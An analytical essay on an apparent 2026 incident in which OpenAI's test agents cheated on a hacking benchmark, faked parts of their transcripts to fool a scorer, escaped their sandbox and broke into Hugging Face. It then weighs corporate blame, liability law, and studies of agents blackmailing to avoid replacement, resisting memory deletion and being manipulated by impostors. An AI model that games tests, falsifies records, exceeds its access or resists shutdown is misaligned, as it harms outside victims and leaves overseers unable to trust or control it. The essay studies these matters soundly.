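An agent with an impossible task started the board by asking others for ideas. Within hours, agents had found how to work out the flag for any task without doing the hacking. But under their instructions, using any method except the intended one would count as failure. After reading a paper about ExploitGym, they also believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. So they began trying to fool the scorer, for example by replacing the target software with an easier version or faking parts of their transcripts.

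OpenAI had not set up a check of this kind, so Wijk and colleagues think the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags. The attack on Hugging Face therefore resulted partly from a false belief about the scoring. If the agents had known there was no such check, they might have cheated without attacking anyone.

OpenAI's technical report explains the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, while 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' attempts. An AI model identified these mentions, and the investigators did not have time to check its results carefully. Under either explanation, the agents were trying to pass a test in ways the instructions ruled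 out.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious. When one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access.

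No agent tried to alert a human. Between three and six considered it, and some wrote that they had no way to do it, although they did not look for one. A system-safety engineer would ask why OpenAI had not given the agents an obvious way to report a problem, while an alignment researcher would ask why so few of them considered reporting at all.

Some agents also acted against their own chances of passing by volunteering for risky experiments that could end their runs but might give the others useful information about the scorer. In July, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the incident a real warning in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, but took some comfort that the system was "just trying to cheat on a test" and had not formed a goal of its own. That still describes how the agents started well, but it does not fully explain why an agent would give up its own task to help others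 cheat. Training in teamwork might explain this without any new goal.

About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked output, which made it look as though an agent had run a different command from the one it ran. The examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents aimed to deceive the automated scorer and rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. The incident is therefore good evidence of coordinated cheating but weaker evidence of a plan to escape human control.

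### What the investigators did not examine

Wijk and colleagues agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six were about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. The investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough or how well the company responded. They also saw almost nothing of what the agents did before 7 July. Their report contains little about management because nobody asked them about it, so the report cannot show that the agents mattered more than the company did.

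The evidence about the agents has limits too. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the transcripts were so long that AI agents did most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators found that it made mistakes and tended to accept the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it read, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

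METR took no payment, though OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report points this out. They also admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future influenced how they handled the drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

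Cotra drew a much stronger conclusion in a personal account. She had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, but was surprised by how many cooperated and how far they went to tamper with their transcripts. She thought the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company.

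Her estimate is a judgement, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. Her account is an alarming version of the agent-centred reading, but it also depends on several of the human causes that the critics want to include. The hidden agents gain control of the company as its staff hand over more and more of their work, and governments and militaries may come to depend on the same systems. She also worries that companies might cover up the warning signs.

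### Would it have happened anyway?

Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that experts saw gaps in safety, security, monitoring and alignment. We can judge which gap mattered most by asking whether the break-in would still have happened if one factor had been different and everything else the same. Nobody has rerun the whole incident this way, so most of the answers are judgements.

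The network is the easiest factor to assess. An agent on a machine with no route to the outside world could not have reached Hugging Face, however strong its tendency to cheat. OpenAI has since removed the package service from this research environment and barred high-risk agents from the live internet, even through other services. Stricter isolation makes some research harder, because agents need software packages, but OpenAI could probably have installed these before the test. Fixing only the package service might not have been enough everywhere, because in May agents in a different training run had reached Hugging Face through another service, which gave them controlled access to web pages.

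The decision to resume on 7 July was also necessary for this break-in, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from tests that began after it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the first agents in their data started at about 21:00 UTC that day, and OpenAI's timeline shows an agent reaching the internet just after midnight. But a delay would have helped only if OpenAI had used the time to change something important. If it had restarted the same test a month later with the same fixes, the result might well have been similar.

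OpenAI closed the known hole, removed the shared password and told the developer, which were sensible fixes for an ordinary software fault. But the agents were still trying to get out, so closing one hole only made them look for another. The people who approved the restart would have had a stronger reason to wait if they had thought of the agents as intruders. This supports the critics, because the mistake was a management decision. It also shows why the agent-centred account is useful, since describing the incident as a set of conventional safeguard failures could encourage the same mistake.

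After the incident, OpenAI tested the safeguards that had been missing. It found that running ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. In other preliminary tests, the second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned", but these results suggest that their behaviour depended heavily on conditions the company chose.

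However, a hundredfold drop might not have prevented the break-in. As a rough illustration, one per cent of 700 agents is seven, and a single agent found the credentials. But seven agents would have had far fewer discoveries to share, and Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a lone agent probably could not. OpenAI could not have run the test with every safeguard on, because the hacking filters that would have prevented the break-in would also have blocked the tasks themselves.

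The models' tendency to cheat was also necessary. An agent that gave up on an impossible task, or stopped when it realised that Hugging Face was out of bounds, would not have joined the attack. The impossible tasks brought this tendency out. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

But the company's decisions contributed to this tendency. OpenAI's later review found that cheating increased over the training runs behind the attack, and that training sometimes rewarded it. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but found a way to copy the original and was rewarded. The research model was also trained while agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. So when staff took no effective action on the signs from late May, they left open a route that the model could learn to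 use. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, mentions media reports that people had warned OpenAI about its training approach. If those reports are accurate, the company could have foreseen the tendency as well as the weakness in its network.

Less capable agents would probably have stayed in the sandbox. On 8 May, an agent tried to get out through the package service and failed, but later agents found several previously unknown flaws. Some steps needed little skill because people had left passwords and tokens exposed online. The researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer says in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* that "the front door was left open" to accounts the agents reached on other services. Taking control of Hugging Face's servers, however, required much more skill.

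Capability was thus necessary for the break-in, but it was also what OpenAI had set out to measure. In the Epoch AI article *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Barry (2026) says that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had led the research group to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. It would have been reasonable for OpenAI to assume they could when it planned the test.

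Earlier detection might have stopped the attack even with all these factors in place. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But an alert had already reached responders on 27 June, and the test continued. OpenAI has since changed its rules and now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That change may therefore matter more than the new monitoring. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, inconclusive evidence was a reason to carry on.

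## Does calling a model misaligned take responsibility off the company?

OpenAI described the break-in as evidence that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Nobody directed the attack on Hugging Face, but people at OpenAI designed the test, switched off the filters and resumed testing after agents had got out. Critics claim that words such as "misaligned" and "rogue" lead people to focus on what the agents did and excuse the company for what it did. Researchers can test part of this claim by asking people whom they blame. The rest depends on what legislators, courts and investigators do when a company says its model acted on its own.

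### From the operator to the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, whose term "moral crumple zone" Dobbe borrowed, described the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), that of a human operator being blamed for a system's failure. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside, blaming the operator protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots misread the situation, but calling this pilot error leaves out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that height and then handed them control at a very bad moment.

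The attack on Hugging Face had no operator like the one in Tempe. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel says OpenAI's message was "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model." *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that many observers also read OpenAI's first announcement as an attempt to shift the blame from its executives and engineers to its AI.

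Unlike an operator, a model can't be fined or sent to prison, so if the blame stops at the model, the victim bears the losses. But a company also has a harder time deflecting blame onto a model than onto an operator. Uber could present its operator as someone who had let down a good product, whereas OpenAI's model was the product. OpenAI also said that agents could do such things "without proper safeguards", which raises the question of who should have provided them.

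### Whom do people blame?

Experiments give some support to Elish's idea. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the human.

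The reverse case has less support. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, described the making of a computer-generated picture in two ways, with the AI as a tool or as an agent. Calling it an agent reduced the responsibility people gave to the artist who used the software, but increased the responsibility they gave to the technologist who built it. The second result is the opposite of what the critics would expect for a developer. However, OpenAI both built the model and ran the test, so the experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger in its case. People may also judge a picture very differently from a break-in.

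Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine*, asked people to assign blame for moral wrongs based on real events. In some versions, the AI had a name, an age, a height and a hobby. People who thought the AI had a more human mind blamed it more. When they had to divide the blame between the AI and the humans involved, they gave the company a smaller share. But when they rated each party separately, they blamed the company no less.

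Which of these questions is more realistic depends on who is asking. A newspaper with room for one headline has to divide attention between the model and the company. A court deciding whether a company was careless is closer to rating the company's responsibility separately. Juries in many American states do divide fault into percentages, but only among parties that can be liable, which excludes models.

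None of these three studies tested the word "misaligned". Giving an AI a hobby makes it sound like a person, while "misaligned" could sound more like "defective", and calling a product defective usually puts responsibility on the manufacturer.

### Does talk of rogue AI lead to the wrong laws?

Klonick (2026), a law professor at St. John's University in New York, is more concerned with legislators than with public opinion. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* distinguishes three explanations of the break-in that circulated in the first week. AI enthusiasts said it happened because OpenAI's models were so capable. People worried about human extinction agreed, but thought this was bad news. Security experts said it happened because OpenAI was bad at containing its models.

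Klonick sides mostly with the security experts. She doesn't think OpenAI staged the incident, but says its apology "doubles as an advertisement", because an AI that hacks a real business by accident must be very powerful. OpenAI also brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives selected customers access to its models for defence. Klonick calls this pattern "criti-hype", a term from the historian Lee Vinsel for criticism that accepts an industry's biggest claims about itself. In Mother Jones' *OpenAI hacking fiasco exposes "deeply insufficient" system to protect the public* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology similarly says that talking about very advanced capabilities gives companies "airtime with decision-makers".

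Klonick's main example of a wrong fix is the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced the day after OpenAI's announcement. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors, argued that "powerful AI systems can go rogue". Klonick replies that a kill switch is meant for a machine that is too powerful, but that in this incident a company had disabled its own safeguards and exposed another business to harm. She adds that the government can already use export controls in much the same way, and that a bad rule is hard to get rid of, citing the cookie notices on websites.

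She would prefer mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, security standards for internal hacking tests, and liability for harm to outsiders. None of these depends on whether a model is about to go rogue.

Evidence that emerged after Klonick wrote supports her doubts about the switch. OpenAI could already have stopped the test on 27 June, but its on-call staff advised that there was no need. A law requiring the ability to stop it would have changed nothing that day. The evidence gives less support to her description of the agents. She concluded that they escaped "because someone left the door open", but when OpenAI closed the route they had been using, they found another.

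Her broader claim, that fear of extinction systematically leads to the wrong regulation, relies heavily on one bill. By her own account, that bill would also make companies report safety incidents, which is the first item on her list. She also quotes Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk, who responded to the break-in by again calling for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. Even if such a ban is unnecessary, it would hardly excuse the companies.

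A related worry is that stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, and people still worried more about the immediate harms.

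This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. But Hoes and Gilardi measured what people worried about after reading headlines, and Klonick's argument is about how Congress uses its limited time. Legislators could choose a poor remedy even if the public stayed worried about all of AI's risks. The experiments also don't show whom people would blame after an accident, or whether years of such stories have effects that a few headlines do not.

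### How a company could use the model as a defence

Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to start with management's decisions because they fear starting with the model would help the company. They say AI companies want the question of who is liable to seem new and exceptionally difficult. If investigators begin by asking why the model behaved as it did, they may end up with a scientific puzzle that nobody can yet solve, and the company can then say it could not have expected the result.

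This matters legally because a company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that developers will argue that a harm was unforeseeable because the exact path to it was new or obscure, and says that accepting this argument would misplace responsibility. American courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A shop that leaves a puddle on the floor can be negligent without knowing which customer will slip. OpenAI may not have known about the particular flaw that its agents used on 8 July, but by then it knew that agents had been getting out.

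Investigators would still need to study the model, because its past behaviour is evidence of what the company could have foreseen. California uses this reasoning in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". But the state needs the models' bad behaviour to show that OpenAI was warned, so it argues that the company was well aware that its models "do not behave predictably" and often take destructive, deceptive and adversarial actions to complete their tasks. An alignment researcher would cite much the same facts as evidence of misalignment.

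### Why an employee's break-in would be simpler

If an OpenAI employee had hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, explains in the opinion piece *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that American law makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired, trained and instructed them. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer".

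The rule requires a wrong by the employee, and legally an AI agent cannot commit one. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to follow it, since the law places duties only on persons. *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Venable, points out that a human who goes beyond an employer's instructions can also be personally liable. With an AI agent, the victim therefore loses both the employee as a possible defendant and the easiest way to hold the employer liable.

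Criminal law has a similar gap. The main American law against hacking applies to people who "intentionally" enter a computer without permission. A company can be guilty of a crime through its employees, but a person must have committed it. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, who thinks a prosecution would probably fail because it would have to show that the company was at least reckless. The security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI "completely reckless", but Calo's test is stricter than the everyday meaning of the word because it requires near certainty that the crime would happen.

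According to Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thinks much of the necessary law already exists and governments mainly need to adapt and enforce it. The intent requirement suggests that enforcement alone would not be enough, at least where nobody at the company wanted the attack. At the end of July, Delangue said Hugging Face would not take legal action at that time.

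That leaves negligence, for which Hugging Face would have to establish what reasonable care requires when a company tests a model like this one, and show that OpenAI fell short of it and that this caused the damage. Weil thought in July that this might be quite difficult. The best argument he could see was that OpenAI should not have relaxed its safeguards, but OpenAI could answer that it needed to do so to find out what the models could do. OpenAI also held most of the evidence.

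The reports of 26 August make negligence look easier to prove. Hugging Face could now point to the decision to resume testing on 7 July, which is harder to defend than the decision to switch off the filters. Future victims may have an even easier case. Calo says that proving a similar incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

### Weil's comparison with wild animals

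Weil wants strict liability, which applies without proof of carelessness. Someone who carries on a dangerous activity pays for the harm that results from its particular danger, even if they were careful. American law applies this rule to blasting with explosives, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. If a tiger escapes from a well-built cage and injures a neighbour, its owner cannot avoid paying by saying that tigers are unpredictable, because their unpredictability is the reason for the rule.

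Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI belongs in the same category. OpenAI had written rules against such behaviour, trained its models to follow them and restricted the test's network access, but the attack happened anyway. Strict liability is meant for activities that remain substantially dangerous even after reasonable precautions. On this argument, a company that says its models are unpredictable and not yet fully under its control has given a reason to hold it liable.

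Weil gives the best reply to the responsibility claim, starting from the same picture of a dangerous AI and reaching the opposite conclusion about the developer. But the reply depends on the legal rule. Weil also considers a rule under which legislators instead treat AI agents like employees. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who is too rough with a customer, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Under this rule, OpenAI would probably be liable for the attack on Hugging Face, because its agents were pursuing the high score they had been told to get, but probably not for a model pursuing a goal of its own that it had picked up in training.

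The table below applies these rules to a model that does harm while pursuing a goal nobody gave it. The right-hand column is an interpretation.

| Rule | What the case would turn on | Effect of showing that the goal was the model's own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal law on hacking | Whether a person intended the break-in, or the company was at least reckless | Helps the company. |
| Negligence | Whether the company took reasonable care against foreseeable harm | Helps the company if the behaviour was a surprise, but hurts it if earlier models had behaved the same way. |
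| Employer's liability, extended to AI agents | Whether the agent did wrong while doing its job | Helps the company, because the agent had abandoned its job. |
| Strict liability for advanced AI | Whether the danger that justifies the rule caused the harm | Does not help the company. |

So the critics are right that misalignment could excuse a company. Under the third rule, a more seriously misaligned model would give the company a better excuse, but only the first two rules are current law. Even the attack on Hugging Face could be a hard case under the third rule, because some agents gave up their own chances of a high score to help others cheat.

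Strict liability would not solve everything, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a test with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on making the test safe, even though that would prevent $10 billion of expected damage.

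Weil proposes requiring companies to insure themselves from when they start using a model internally, or even earlier. Some risks are too large to insure, so he would also let courts award punitive damages after smaller incidents, in proportion to the uninsurable risk the company took. He points to bills in Rhode Island and New York based on the principle that a developer should pay if its AI does something that would be a legal wrong if a human did it, as long as no user or intermediary intended it or was negligent.

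Some people would rather keep the negligence standard, so that a company does not have to pay for an accident it could not have foreseen or avoided. The August reports make the attack on Hugging Face a weaker example for Weil than it seemed in July. He had said that OpenAI's precautions were "not obviously careless", which is much harder to say about resuming the test. This does not defeat his proposal, because strict liability would cover careless companies too.

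The critics might still have a reason to dislike strict liability. A victim who doesn't need to prove carelessness has less reason to ask who approved the restart and what they knew. The company would pay, but the public might never learn which decisions caused the harm.

### Where do the official inquiries stand?

By mid-November 2026, no court had ruled on OpenAI's responsibility for the break-in. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, made its industry-wide investigation public on 30 September. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), the FTC sent OpenAI and its rival Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long, on 14 October, and required Anthropic executives to testify on 26 October. By 4 November it had taken no formal action against either company. The investigation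 also covers METR, which helped investigate the agents' behaviour.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejects the idea of rogue AI. He said in September that reviews of the logs showed systems following instructions, not acting on their own. His account would make it easier to hold companies responsible, but it poorly describes the attack on Hugging Face, where agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task.

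Nguyen and colleagues also list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of Alabama, Montana and Florida. They complain that much of the public discussion of these inquiries slips into talk of rogue agents.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Newsit's Greek report *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* says that formal proceedings could begin in December or January, citing anonymous sources quoted by Bloomberg. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's annual sales. It has exemptions for research, but the sources said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess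 risks.

California has gone furthest by suing OpenAI on 16 November. It claims that the company misled the public about safety and that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a whole community. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks. California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

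OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit comes close to the defence critics have warned about. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He also describes OpenAI's efforts to address "misaligned model activity", including stronger safeguards and the published reports. His reply presents misalignment as an industry-wide problem but does not deny that OpenAI has to deal with it.

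A few days earlier, the American consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to the Russian trade news site Sostav. The groups say the companies cannot adequately control the systems they are building, and want them to suspend further AI development.

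## Do tests of misaligned behaviour measure the model or the situation built around it?

A model's record of bad behaviour can count against its maker in court. Part of that record comes from laboratory tests in which researchers put the model in an invented situation and watch whether it lies, sabotages something or disobeys. The results are a main source of evidence for scenarios in which a misaligned AI escapes control. But the researchers also write the emails the model reads, choose its goal and decide what other actions it can take, so a harmful action may result as much from the situation as from the model.

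The best-known test first appeared in Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. In the test, Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair.

Anthropic then tested 16 models, including other companies', in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes stress tests in simulated companies, in which leading models chose harmful actions when under enough pressure. Besides blackmail, the tests covered corporate espionage, where a model could send confidential files to a competitor. The experimenters varied whether the model's goals conflicted with those of the people around it and whether it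 faced a threat such as replacement. Goal conflicts and threats both made harmful actions more common, and *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) later found the same in a larger set of tests.

The same model can blackmail at very different rates in different situations. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 65 per cent of runs when the secret was an affair and 36 per cent when it was bribery. Giving the model a suitable role in its instructions cut these rates to 11 and 8 per cent.

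### The comparison with talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Those experiments seemed to succeed until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Summerfield and his co-authors think research on scheming is repeating some of the same mistakes.

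Critics object that much of the evidence is anecdotal. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

Many studies also lack a proper control condition. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and they did. The researchers presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities from testers. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the result could equally show that models follow instructions.

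The blackmail test illustrates their complaint about leading scenarios. Its designers acknowledged in their supplementary material that they had put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal. A menacing story can also make an ordinary result look alarming. Researchers may report that a model resists shutdown if they tell it both to finish a set of maths problems and to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working. But a model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better.

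Finally, they object to describing models as "pretending" or "willing" without evidence for the beliefs and desires those words imply. They compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly. The audience can't tell from the performance how the actor behaves at home.

Summerfield and colleagues don't deny that AI could scheme or even threaten humanity. They want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

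### Can a contrived test reveal a disposition?

Some experimenters claim less than their critics suppose. One team that caught a model lying about insider trading called its single example an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how often this would happen in practice. One contrived scenario is enough to show that a model can behave this way.

A contrived scenario can also reveal a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever hits it, and hitting it would reveal that. Rare conditions matter more when a model is widely used. If a company runs a model a million times a day, and one run in 100,000 resembles the blackmail scenario, there will be about ten such runs a day.

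However, an extreme enough situation might make almost any model misbehave. Järviniemi and colleagues raise this concern about tests that find models resisting shutdown. The models may have a general tendency to protect themselves, or researchers may be able to design situations that manipulate them into almost any behaviour. One way to tell these apart is to remove the threat of shutdown, keep everything else the same and see whether the behaviour changes.

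Summerfield and colleagues accept that fast progress in AI sometimes justifies publishing early results, but think the field has put too much weight on speed. They also respond to the argument that the ability to scheme is dangerous enough on its own. They agree that it is dangerous, but think it is less so than a tendency to scheme unprompted, because people can tell a fully obedient model what to do. This is reassuring only if the right people give the instructions.

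### Twenty researchers try to break six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents in a live setting instead of a scripted one. In early 2026, they gave six agents email accounts, file storage, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many of the researchers tried to make something go wrong.

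They often succeeded. One researcher told an agent called Ash a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its email account as a "nuclear" option. After the researcher approved this twice, Ash wiped its own email set-up, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but then forwarded the entire email that contained it.

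Shapira and colleagues describe 11 main cases without counting them by cause. The count below is an interpretation.

| What happened | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent did what someone other than its owner asked | 6 | An agent handed over a list of 124 emails. |
| Someone posed as the owner | 2 | A researcher copied the owner's display name and got an agent to delete its memory files. |
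| An outsider controlled a file that the agent treated as its rules | 1 | A researcher invented a "holiday" on which the agent should try to shut other agents down. |
| The model's provider interfered | 1 | Answers about a jailed Hong Kong publisher broke off with an error message. |
| Mostly successful cooperation | 1 | One agent taught another to download research papers. |

So nine of the 11 cases depended on ownership, identity or permissions, and none began with an agent pursuing a harmful aim of its own. Ash came closest to having one. After it published researchers' names without their consent, one of them made it feel guilty, or at least act guilty, and got one concession after another from it. But Ash refused to delete its whole memory file, saying that it would not "cease existing as a coherent agent".

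This is useful evidence for the critics, because most of these failures concern who may tell an agent to do what, which the people who set it up partly decide. But it is weak evidence that the models had no harmful aims. The researchers mostly tried to manipulate the agents, so they found many ways to do it. The agents also rarely acted without instructions, which left them little opportunity to pursue aims of their own. At Hugging Face, by contrast, nobody had tricked the agents into attacking.

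The owners are not entirely to blame for failures of permission either. Shapira and colleagues separate faults that better engineering could probably fix from deeper limits of current models. Putting the owner's permanent user number in an agent's instructions would help protect against impostors on Discord. But a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it cannot reliably tell whose orders to follow. Better permissions would limit the damage but would not remove that weakness.

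### Why nobody can divide the blame in half

Two of the six agents, Doug and Mira, ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and had the same owner. When a researcher asked each of them to move a file, Doug refused and Mira moved it. Since they shared a model, the difference must come from their earlier conversations, their set-ups or chance. The other four agents ran on a different model, Kimi K2.5, but they also had different owners and faced different requests. Comparing the two groups therefore couldn't separate the effect of the model from the effects of these other differences.

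Behaviour depends on the model and the situation together. Suppose researchers run two models 100 times each, with and without a threat of replacement, and count how often each model blackmails someone.

| | Threat | No threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 60 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 |

Removing the threat prevents all 60 cases of blackmail, and so does replacing Model A with Model B. It therefore makes no sense to ask what percentage of the harm is the model's fault, any more than to ask how much of a fire is due to the match and how much to the oxygen.

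Researchers have to vary both the model and the threat to discover that the harm requires a particular combination of the two. They would attribute the harm to the threat alone if they tested only Model A, with and without the threat, and to the model alone if they tested both models but always included the threat.

Even then, the answer depends on which models and situations a study includes. The situation will seem to matter more if all the models come from companies that train them in much the same way, and the model will seem to matter more if the models differ widely but the situations are all slight variations on one story. A finding that the situation explains most of the behaviour therefore applies only to the models and situations in that study.

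### Twelve changes to the situation

Järviniemi and colleagues, most of whom also work at AISI, have come closest to running the study needed to address this problem. They tested 23 models in 11 environments and collected 628,653 samples. In one environment, a model sorts messages for a chief executive and could hide one that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, a model filters spam and could misfile a security alert about an AI.

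They varied 12 features of each environment as independently as they could. Six were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent that pursues goals and thinks about consequences. Examples are a threat to the model, a conflict of goals and whether a human will review its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and explicit instructions to behave well. They then fitted this equation:

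odds of a forbidden action = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b is the starting point for a particular model in a particular environment, and each c is the effect of one feature. The odds of something happening are the chance that it does divided by the chance that it doesn't. A feature that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, and a rate of 33 per cent to about 50 per cent.

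Strategic and non-strategic features predicted behaviour about equally well. Both sets of features belong to the situation, so this result doesn't show an equal split between the model and the situation. Models differ partly in b, which the study doesn't break down, and partly in how they respond to the same change. Adding irrelevant text, for example, made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less, and had almost no effect on Google's.

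The results give the agent-centred account some support. Giving a model a goal, or creating a conflict between its goals and people's, had large effects. Where either made a clear difference, it increased forbidden behaviour in 92 per cent of cases. There was also some evidence that more capable models react more strongly to goal conflicts, but strategic features as a group did not become more important with capability. Whether the forbidden action would work made little difference, which counts against the idea that the models were carefully planning for an outcome. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that the clues about this were often subtle, so models may have missed them.

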